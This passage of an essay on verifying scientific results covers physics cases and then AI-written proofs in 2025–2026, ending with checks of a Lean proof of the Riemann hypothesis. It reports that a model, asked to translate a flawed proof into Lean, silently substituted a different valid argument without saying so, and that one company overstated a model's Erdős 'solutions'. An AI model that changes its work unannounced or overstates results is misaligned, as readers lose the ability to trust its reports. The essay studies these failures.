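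Meanwhile the Keck Array, a set of similar telescopes at the same site, had also detected the B-modes at more than five sigma, as *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) reports. This was good evidence against a fault in BICEP2, but the Keck Array had observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency, so it received the same radiation from the dust. The five-sigma result made random noise an unlikely explanation for the B-modes, but did not show whether they came from the early universe or from our galaxy.

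### Four teams and one image

The choices people make when they analyse data can also mislead them, and the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) collaboration tried to measure that effect. In April 2017 it observed the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 with radio telescopes around the world. Each pair of telescopes supplies one piece of information about the image, and there were so few pairs that many different images fit the data. Analysts therefore had to add assumptions about what a plausible image looks like.

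The collaboration divided its imaging group into four teams. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) explains that the teams could not discuss their images with one another, or even which data might be poor. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, an older method that builds up an image from bright points. The others searched for images that fit the data and met conditions such as smoothness. The teams also practised on synthetic data for which the organisers knew the correct image. This resembled LIGO's injections, except that the participants knew the data were artificial.

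All four teams produced a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly as large as an orange on the Moon would look from Earth. Other features varied a good deal, according to *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024). The teams were less independent than the arrangement suggests, because they shared one set of recordings, and trained astronomers could see signs of a ring before making any image.

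*Coloring Black Holes* (2026) describes how the group then replaced individual judgement with a more mechanical procedure. Three programs produced images with systematically chosen settings, and the group averaged the images into the picture it released in April 2019.

Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, was harder to image because its appearance changes within minutes. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that five teams were not comfortable submitting only one image or movie each, so the organisers let them submit three. If a collaboration asks for only one answer, it may not learn how unsure its analysts are.

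In 2022 Makoto Miyoshi and two colleagues in Japan reanalysed the public M87 data and found a bright core and a jet, but no ring. They argued that the ring was an artefact of the gaps between telescopes and of the narrow field of view that the collaboration had assumed. The collaboration rejected their analysis, and several other groups recovered the ring from the same data with different software. In January 2024 the collaboration published an image from 2018 observations, which included an additional telescope in Greenland. The ring was the same size, although its brightest part had moved. The four teams that made the first image had all used the same week's data, so their agreement could show that the ring did not depend on one group's choices, but not that it would appear in new observations.

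### The muon's hidden clock

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab took elaborate precautions against bias. A muon behaves like a tiny spinning magnet whose strength is proportional to a number called g. In the simplest theory g is exactly 2, but particles that briefly appear around the muon make it slightly larger. Physicists can calculate how much the known particles should increase g, so a different measured value might reveal unknown ones.

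An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had found such a disagreement, which grew to about 3.5 sigma as the calculations improved. The Fermilab experiment was designed to measure the same quantity four times as precisely. Muons circled in a magnetic ring, and the result depended on how fast the direction of their spin turned.

*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the collaboration hid this rate from itself. Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration set the clock to a slightly wrong frequency and kept its value secret. Five groups analysed the turning rate, each adding its own secret offset so that they could not compare answers and drift towards agreement. Shortly before the end, they switched to a common offset and compared results. This exposed small problems in two of the seven analyses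 used in the final average, and correcting them shifted those results by a few parts per billion. The outside physicists revealed the clock's true frequency only after the collaboration had frozen every part of the calculation.

The precautions mattered because the corrections in the last three years of data added up to 572 parts per billion, about four times the total uncertainty of 139. Someone who could see the answer might have stopped looking for further corrections once it matched Brookhaven's. But hiding the answer could not reveal an effect that nobody had thought of. Dedicated laser tests uncovered a small change in the detectors' response when many particles arrived at once, which largely explained an odd slow trend in data the collaboration had already published.

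Fermilab's final result, from June 2025, gives half the difference between g and 2 as 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, emphasise how stable the measured value has been over the decades. The Fermilab team reused Brookhaven's ring magnet, so the two experiments were not fully independent. An experiment in preparation in Japan will use a different magnet and much slower muons.

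The theoretical prediction was less stable. By 2023 the measured value was about five sigma above the standard prediction of 2020, which relied on data from electron-positron collisions. Results from a new experiment in Russia then disagreed with the older collision data, and large computer calculations based directly on the theory of quarks gave a higher prediction. In 2025 an international group of theorists adopted a prediction based on these calculations, which largely removed the disagreement. The measurement had been right, but the five-sigma gap had depended on an underestimate of the uncertainty in the theory.

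### The mass of the W boson

One measurement of the W boson's mass also disagrees with theory, but the other experiments agree with theory. The CDF collaboration had recorded about four million W bosons at Fermilab before the collider there shut down in 2011. In April 2022, Aaltonen, Amerio and colleagues reported a mass of 80,433.5 MeV, with an uncertainty of 9.4, in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CDF II detector*. (An MeV is a thousandth of a GeV.) The standard theory's prediction was about seven sigma lower, at about 80,357 with an uncertainty of 6.

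A W boson often decays into an electron or muon and a neutrino, which escapes. To measure the W's mass, physicists compare the momentum of the electron or muon, sometimes combined with an estimate of the neutrino's, with simulations for different W masses. An error of 0.1% in the momentum scale would shift the result by about 80 MeV, as much as the whole disagreement. Some other experiments set the scale from the known mass of the Z boson. CDF started from the alignment and working principles of its tracking chamber and used the Z as a test, an approach that *The precision measurement of the W boson mass* (2024) defends as more robust.

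The CMS collaboration made the most precise independent check. In *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024), it analysed 117 million events and hid the result behind a random offset of up to 500 MeV until it had settled its methods. It also tested those methods on the Z boson, which can decay into two muons. The physicists treated one muon as an invisible neutrino, measured the Z mass from the other, and recovered the known value. They measured the W mass as 80,360.2 MeV, in agreement with the theory.

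Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar (2026), in *Mass and Width of the W Boson*, list the measurements as they stood in May 2026.

| Experiment | W mass (MeV) | Difference from the prediction of 80,357 |
|---|---|---|
| LEP (four experiments combined) | 80,376 ± 33 | +19 |
| DØ | 80,383 ± 23 | +26 |
| LHCb | 80,354 ± 32 | −3 |
| ATLAS | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 | +9.5 |
| CMS | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 | +3.2 |
| CDF | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 | +76.5 |

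A working group with experts from CDF and the other collaborations that study the W at proton colliders found a probability of only 0.06% that all these results are compatible. Without CDF, the probability is 96.9%. The official world average, 80,362.5 MeV with an uncertainty of 7.7, therefore excludes CDF. Agreement among the other experiments is fairly strong evidence, because they include LEP's measurements from electron–positron collisions and DØ's from the same collider as CDF.

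Every measurement at a proton collider depends on a model of how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, and the disagreement shrinks when all the measurements use the same one. When Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, CDF's uncertainty rose from 9.4 to 16 MeV. With that larger uncertainty, CDF's value was almost four sigma from the other measurements and about 4.5 from theory. Much of the original seven-sigma disagreement therefore depended on which model of the proton CDF used.

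Nobody has found an error that would explain the rest. *Double Parton Scattering Effects on the Measurement of the W-Boson Mass* (2024) suggests that in some collisions a second pair of particles inside the protons also collided, and that CDF's calibration only partly corrected for the debris, but it does not establish how large the effect was. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) notes that the Fermilab measurements relied mainly on the transverse mass, which combines the momentum of the electron or muon with an estimate of the neutrino's, while ATLAS relied mainly, and CMS entirely, on the momentum of the electron or muon. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, because DØ's measurement was also made at Fermilab and agrees with the theory.

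CDF has not withdrawn its result. CERN Courier's *CDF addresses W-mass doubt* (2025) describes a new study by Ashutosh Kotwal, a member of the collaboration, who used muons from cosmic rays to look for hidden distortions in the tracking chamber. The study supported the claimed accuracy of 25 parts per million, or about 2 MeV. If it is right, the momentum scale cannot account for a gap of 70 MeV. Fischer and colleagues still use CDF's mass for the Z boson, from the same 2022 paper, but leave out its mass for the W.

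*New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions* (Dumé, 2026) quotes Christoph Paus, a leader of the CMS measurement, as saying that the mystery is fading. Most of the evidence supports him, but it consists of other experiments disagreeing with CDF, not an identified fault like the cable in OPERA's case. CDF cannot collect new data, so an explanation would have to come from its existing data or from a better understanding of how it analysed them.

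## AI-written proofs and how they were checked, 2025 and 2026

CDF cannot collect new data, so physicists may never learn why its W boson is too heavy. Mathematicians are better placed, because a proof contains its own evidence and anyone can go back over it. But in 2025 and 2026, AI models began to write proofs faster than people could read them. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Fifteen months later, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in one day. How far others could rely on such results depended on who had checked them and how.

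### Problems that someone had already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The website listed a problem as "open" if Bloom did not know of a solution, so an open problem might already have a published solution. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, an online briefing, GPT-5 had found ten existing papers and no new proofs. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

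The solutions were correct, so checking the proofs more carefully would not have exposed the mistake. Referees also judge whether a result is new, which a proof assistant cannot check. The question of novelty came up again in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs for several Erdős problems and another AI system, Aristotle, translated them into Lean. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that one of the problems, number 397, had been a question in China's selection test for the 2012 Olympiad team.

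A project called First Proof tests AI systems on problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online. The organisers of LIGO's blind injections also knew the right answer in advance. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their own research. Experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that expert referees graded four AI systems on the ten problems in the second batch, and at least one system passed on seven of them.

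### Counterexamples that anyone can check

The easiest AI results to check were counterexamples that a reader could test by calculation. The best known disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. Such a map takes a list of numbers and uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication to produce another list of the same length. This one has two inputs:

F(x, y) = (x + (x + y)², y − (x + y)²)

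Its Jacobian matrix contains the rates at which each output changes with each input. If s stands for x + y, the first row is 1 + 2s and 2s, and the second row is −2s and 1 − 2s. The determinant is (1 + 2s)(1 − 2s) + 4s², which equals 1 for all x and y. The map also has an inverse. The two outputs add up to s, so subtracting s² from the first gives x and adding s² to the second gives y. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.

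In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The AI model Claude Fable 5 helped to find it. Two calculations are enough to check it. The first confirms that the determinant is a nonzero constant. The map has degree 7, so its derivatives have degree at most 6 and the determinant could have terms up to degree 18. All of the 1,330 possible terms except the constant must cancel. The second calculation confirms that the map sends two different points to the same output, so it has no inverse. Adding inputs that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in any larger number of variables.

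Within a day, somebody had confirmed the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the map was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. A sceptic can therefore check it without knowing anything about the model, as with the certificates that SAT solvers produce. The case of two inputs, which interests experts most, is still open.

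Hadamard matrices are just as easy to check. These are square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. For example, the rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − + form one of size 4. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every multiple of 4, but the smallest such size with no known example was 668. In August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, with help from Claude, announced matrices for all twelve of the missing sizes below 2,000. A computer can check the one of size 668 almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

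### Nine readers for one proof

The unit distance conjecture could not be settled this way, because a counterexample to it involves infinitely many arrangements of points. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 has about 2n such pairs, and a finer grid can have more. If the spacing is 1/5, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, four along the grid lines and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². That gives about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, each such point has 36 neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 18n pairs. Better grids keep raising the multiple of n, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has many more pairs than these grids, and specifically that for any positive ε the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

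In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. It showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) pairs. The argument uses number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with further numbers such as √2. Nine mathematicians verified the proof and wrote an explanation that let others use the method. The twelve referees of Hales's proof, by contrast, had not reached a definite verdict. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, name the OpenAI result among the few from AI companies that they consider well done, because it added to understanding and other mathematicians built on it.

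An AI-written proof can be harder to judge than one by a person. The editors and referees Greiffenhagen interviewed focused on the places where they expected trouble and skipped the rest. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, call part of this skill a "smell test". A weak argument by a person usually has superficial faults that alert an expert, while an AI model can write text that looks flawless but contains an elementary mistake. In his own essay, Tao adds that people leave traces of difficulty in their writing, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which readers can use to see where to slow down. A model may present hard and routine steps as equally easy, so a referee has less reason to skip anything.

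Another result was checked in several ways. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them do, and the previous best figure was about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe how mathematicians condensed the argument, reviewers looked for particular gaps, and a Lean formalization followed. Someone later obtained the same bounds by a different method. A second proof of this kind is especially valuable because it cannot contain the same mistake in the same step.

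### Rewriting a proof to make it readable

Experts sometimes found it easier to replace a machine's argument than to read it. On 26 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported, in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a specified value. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, but under the hypothesis no method can reduce it below some fixed fraction c, so 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The new algorithm goes below every such fraction.

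Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it. All of them lost that support, so computer scientists had good reason to examine the algorithm at once. It came with a Lean proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days before the *Times* report.

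The simpler proofs added little certainty that the result was correct, because the kernel had already checked the steps, but they made the idea accessible to people. The accounts that mathematicians wrote of Perelman's proof made its ideas accessible and also added certainty, because nobody had checked that proof by machine.

A result about the six-dimensional sphere followed a similar course. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked whether complex numbers can serve as coordinates on this sphere in a consistent way. On 23 August 2026 Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript, produced by Claude under Alpöge's direction, showing that they can. Philip Engel then wrote a self-contained exposition for human readers, and Boris Alexeev formalized the proof in Lean so that Lean's kernel could check it.

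### The two Navier–Stokes proofs

For its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI published a written version and a Lean version together. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force, and the fluid cannot be compressed. The term (u·∇)u could make the speed grow without limit because it involves the velocity twice. In a simpler equation, a quantity y that starts at 1 and grows at a rate of y² equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, which becomes infinite at t = 1. Viscosity works against this growth by smoothing the flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can still reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

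On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had proved in 88 hours that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The written proof is 166 pages long. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours and produced about 230,000 lines of code. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that it would not hurry its evaluation. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blowup with no outside force, also produced with heavy AI assistance.

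Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code does not confirm the 166 pages, although readers assumed it did. As an illustration, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. Their proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which Lean accepted even though the original proof was wrong.

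This can happen whenever the only test is whether the kernel accepts a proof of the given statement. A model that tries to translate a flawed step will fail until it finds a different argument, and it doesn't have to report the change.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the given function F, while the Lean proof uses m + 5. The usual way to solve the equation is to split F into waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies k. Solving it can multiply a wave of frequency k by up to about |k|, but each extra derivative of F tightens the bound on that wave by a factor of |k|. With four extra derivatives, each wave contributes at most about 1/|k|³.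 The number of waves with a frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r/r³, or 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof requires a bound of 1/|k|⁴, which needs a fifth derivative.

The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure far from the origin. The Lean version reaches the bound by a different argument, so it contains a quantity that the paper's version does not, and neither version implies the other. GPT-6 Astra found each discrepancy in about three minutes when Bastounis and colleagues asked it to look for mistranslations.

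They do not say that either written lemma is false. Their examples also do not affect the theorem, since the Lean proof reaches it by its own steps, provided that the formal statement matches the informal one. Liu describes the dispute as partly about whether the two statements match, but the discrepancies are inside the proof. They matter to readers who want to use the paper, because anyone who cites the four-derivative bound relies on a claim that the kernel has not checked.

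Robertson and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their four-colour proof by treating the data file as official and the drawings as illustrations. OpenAI could declare the Lean version to be the proof, but it would then have to correct the paper or mark the lemmas that differ.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general even harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no computer can solve in every case. They reason that whether a mathematical phrase makes sense can depend on the answer to a problem of that kind. This rules out a program that translates every text correctly, but a particular paper can still be checked lemma by lemma, as they did.

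Avigad and colleagues, seven specialists in formalization, wrote in October that there seemed to be little doubt that OpenAI's solution was correct, although they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Almost all their evidence was the Lean version. Before it became possible to formalize a proof within a day, an unreadable paper would have had to wait for someone to decipher it. Fortnow pointed out in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that researchers were now using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster and Alpöge had held back a related result because the Lean check was unfinished.

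### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The papers credit "OpenAI" and have no human authors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Lamport had found the same pattern in journals. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI repaired fourteen other manuscripts within days.

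People who described the release gave different figures for how much of it Lean had checked, mainly because they were counting different things.

| Figure | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 42% | main results with a Lean formalization | OpenAI's description of the repository |
| about 45% | papers with some Lean code | Buzzard |
| 290 | theorems with Lean code | Buzzard |
| about 38 of the 290 | theorems whose Lean code does not state the paper's main result | Buzzard |

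*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) quotes the first figure, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, repeat it as the share with complete Lean certificates. Buzzard's counts, on Xena, include code that proves only an intermediate result. His 45% would be about 325 papers, more than the 290 theorems, which is possible if several papers share a theorem. Without the 38, about 250 theorems have code that at least states the main result. The repository also changed after its release. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorted the results by what their Lean code covered. It first listed one result as having no formal proof of its main claim, and later reported that a link to one had appeared.

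Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, is one of the 38. The paper claims to prove it in full, but the Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the full proof, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

Even when code covers a main result, its formal statement may differ from the paper's. In one example from *LeanReviewBench* (2026), the paper requires a two-dimensional object but the formal statement leaves out the dimension, an omission acknowledged in the accompanying notes. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. In mid-November, Buzzard said that people still had not done the necessary tests for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

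Software can do part of this work. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, in which an AI model proposes the formal theorem that corresponds to each claim in a paper and ordinary software checks whether the theorem's proof is complete. It classified about 92% of 98 test items correctly. That is useful for finding gaps, but an 8% error rate leaves many wrong labels across several hundred papers.

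For the papers without Lean code, readers have to check the argument itself. Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of the 372 problems have a counterexample as their answer, and even some of those, like the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, need expert reading. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking program that Liu helped develop, found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI papers it was tested on. In OSVerify, one AI agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them. Liu does not claim that these mistakes invalidate the theorems, and 11 papers are little evidence about the other 711. The mistakes do suggest that the model that wrote the papers did not judge them reliably.

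### Formalizing what people had already proved

AI can also be used to check the existing literature. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13.4 million lines long, that Claude had written in 11 days. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine it. He put the code in an isolated part of his computer, since nobody knew what it might do, but the computer ran out of memory while compiling it. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main library. He also ran a program that compares what the code proves with a separate statement of the theorem.

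Buzzard wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from the proof, because he had already been 99.9% sure the theorem was true. The proof follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor. It covers only prime exponents of 17 or more, and an earlier formal proof covers the smaller ones. The speed of the work impressed him. He expects similar projects to expose papers that rest on results "known to the experts" but never written down.

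Formalization had already revealed mistakes of this kind. Axiom's proof of the classification exposed the error in Walter's 1986 article, which had survived for forty years. Smaller mistakes appear even in the most prestigious journal. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team formalized 50 theorem statements by hand, reviewed the results, and asked two AI models to look for discrepancies. The models found nothing important in 32 papers. In seven, the published theorem was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually one that any specialist would supply. In the remaining 11, the mistake was in the team's Lean code.

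The last figure, 11 of 50, is the most worrying because it is high even though people had written and reviewed these statements with care. Similarly, FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections by October 2026. Trying to prove the statements can expose some of these mistakes, and by then AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 from the *Annals*.

Formalization can also show an author that part of a proof is missing. Fukui reports that a reviewer advised him to formalize his sixty-page manuscript in Lean. The kernel accepted the steps that reduced his theorem to one remaining claim. Fukui saw that the manuscript contained no proof of this claim only after it had been isolated. A referee might have found the gap by asking a question, as Katz did with Wiles. The gap became visible in Lean because any step without a proof has to appear as an explicit assumption.

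### New rules for authors and libraries

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explained that they had changed their rules because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences had drawn about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November, so the limit did not reduce the referees' work.

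A video is better evidence of understanding than a paper, though an author can read from a script. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees go further, according to Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026). Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

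Avigad and colleagues are more concerned about what happens to the formal proofs. They want nearly all of mathematics to be formalized eventually, but they want people to coordinate the work and keep its quality high, and they think a bad formalization is worse than none. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions while a team of volunteers was already working on them. The volunteers found that cleaning up the AI's code was more work than starting again, so they discarded it. Nobody doubted the theorems, so the code was of little use if others couldn't build on it.

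*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) builds on such code to formalize a theorem connecting the Monster group with a function from number theory. Guu joined Axiom's proof of the classification to another large Lean library. The two used different versions of Lean and represented one of the key objects in different ways, so he had to prove that the representations agreed. He also warns that a definition may change between versions without users noticing, or may never have meant what its name suggests. For example, if a library defined "prime" to mean a prime larger than 3, it could contain a correct proof that every "prime" leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. Later projects could rely on this result without noticing that it is false for 2 and 3. Users cannot reread every definition after each update, so Guu concludes that they will have to trust the people who maintain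 the library. Hardwig's account of relying on experts applies to these maintainers much as it did to the physicists at Stanford.

In an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao describes five stages of problem-solving. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the last two, so Tao expects a backlog of proofs that have been verified but not yet absorbed. He recommends the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, which asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and holds that credit and responsibility belong to people.

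Tao also argues that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attribution. He considers a proof that no person can explain incomplete, even if a machine has checked it. This is stricter than the *Annals* policy, which lets referees leave parts of a computer-assisted proof unread. It would have excluded Appel and Haken's proof if "explain" meant going through every case, but they could explain their method and say exactly what the computer had done. On the day OpenAI's 722 papers appeared, nobody could do that for most of them.

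## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

Levent Alpöge could not explain all of his proof of the Riemann hypothesis when he released it on 20 November 2026. By the standard Tao had proposed, he should have waited until he could give an expert-level talk on it. But a day later, the people who maintain Lean and its library announced that they had full confidence in the result.

### The hypothesis

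For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Euler found that the zeta function also equals a product in which each prime p contributes a factor of 1/(1 − 1/p^s), so the function carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function has a value everywhere except at 1 and is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

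The position of the zeros determines how evenly the primes are spread. A number near t has roughly a 1 in ln t chance of being prime, and adding up these chances for the numbers up to x estimates how many of them are prime. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than √x, which is about the slowest growth possible.

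Alpöge's proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions. One of them is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, which helps to compare the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave 3. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. He also warns that "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often refers to a statement about much broader families of functions. Results that assume this broader statement are still conditional.

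### What Alpöge released

Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, published a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, but no written proof. The archive has about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments.

The note only outlines the idea. According to Maier, the argument derives from a method that Stepanov used to prove an analogous theorem about curves over finite number systems. To put an upper limit on the number of points of some kind, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes several times at each of them. The polynomial x³(x − 1)³, for example, vanishes three times at 0 and three times at 1. A nonzero polynomial of degree D in one variable has at most D zeros, counted this way, so if it vanishes M times at each of N points, N is at most D/M. Vanishing several times has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because it is defined using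 derivatives.

Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function on one group into a similar function on another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the length of the chain grows like √X. After a first look, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

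Quanta Magazine also reported that Claude's attempts at a readable version had run to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Thomas Bloom said that this length surprised him more than the claim did. According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge explained on 23 November that the number had been a joke and apologised for the confusion. He also admitted that his code was full of rubbish, but pointed out that it compiled. Readers had to take his word for the page count, but anyone with a large enough computer could check the code.

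The timing of the announcement was also a reason not to rely on Anthropic's word. Alpöge obtained the result on 16 November and announced it one day after the company's stock-market debut. In his note, he rejected the cynical interpretation of the timing.

### The first day

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who also edits a number theory journal, began checking the archive on the day of its release. He kept a public log of each test in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The log covers most of the first day's events described below.

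| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | Lean finished compiling all 175,187 files without errors |
| about 18:17 | Lean's own kernel finished rechecking every file |
| 19:05 | nanoda, a separately written kernel, accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof of its own correctness, accepted it after just over three minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche confirmed that the five main theorems matched the official statements |
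| about 21:55 | lean4lean, another kernel, finished checking every file |
| 22:05 | Sutherland last updated the page, with three longer runs still unfinished |
| 21 November, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof |

Some of the tools had trouble with a proof of this size. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps and passed after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche.

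Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, starting again from Alpöge's archive. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they finished on 21 November with no errors.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The paper answers four questions that Buzzard had published on Xena nine days earlier for judging whether an AI-written Lean proof can be trusted: whether the formal statement matches what people mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

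### Does the statement say what people mean?

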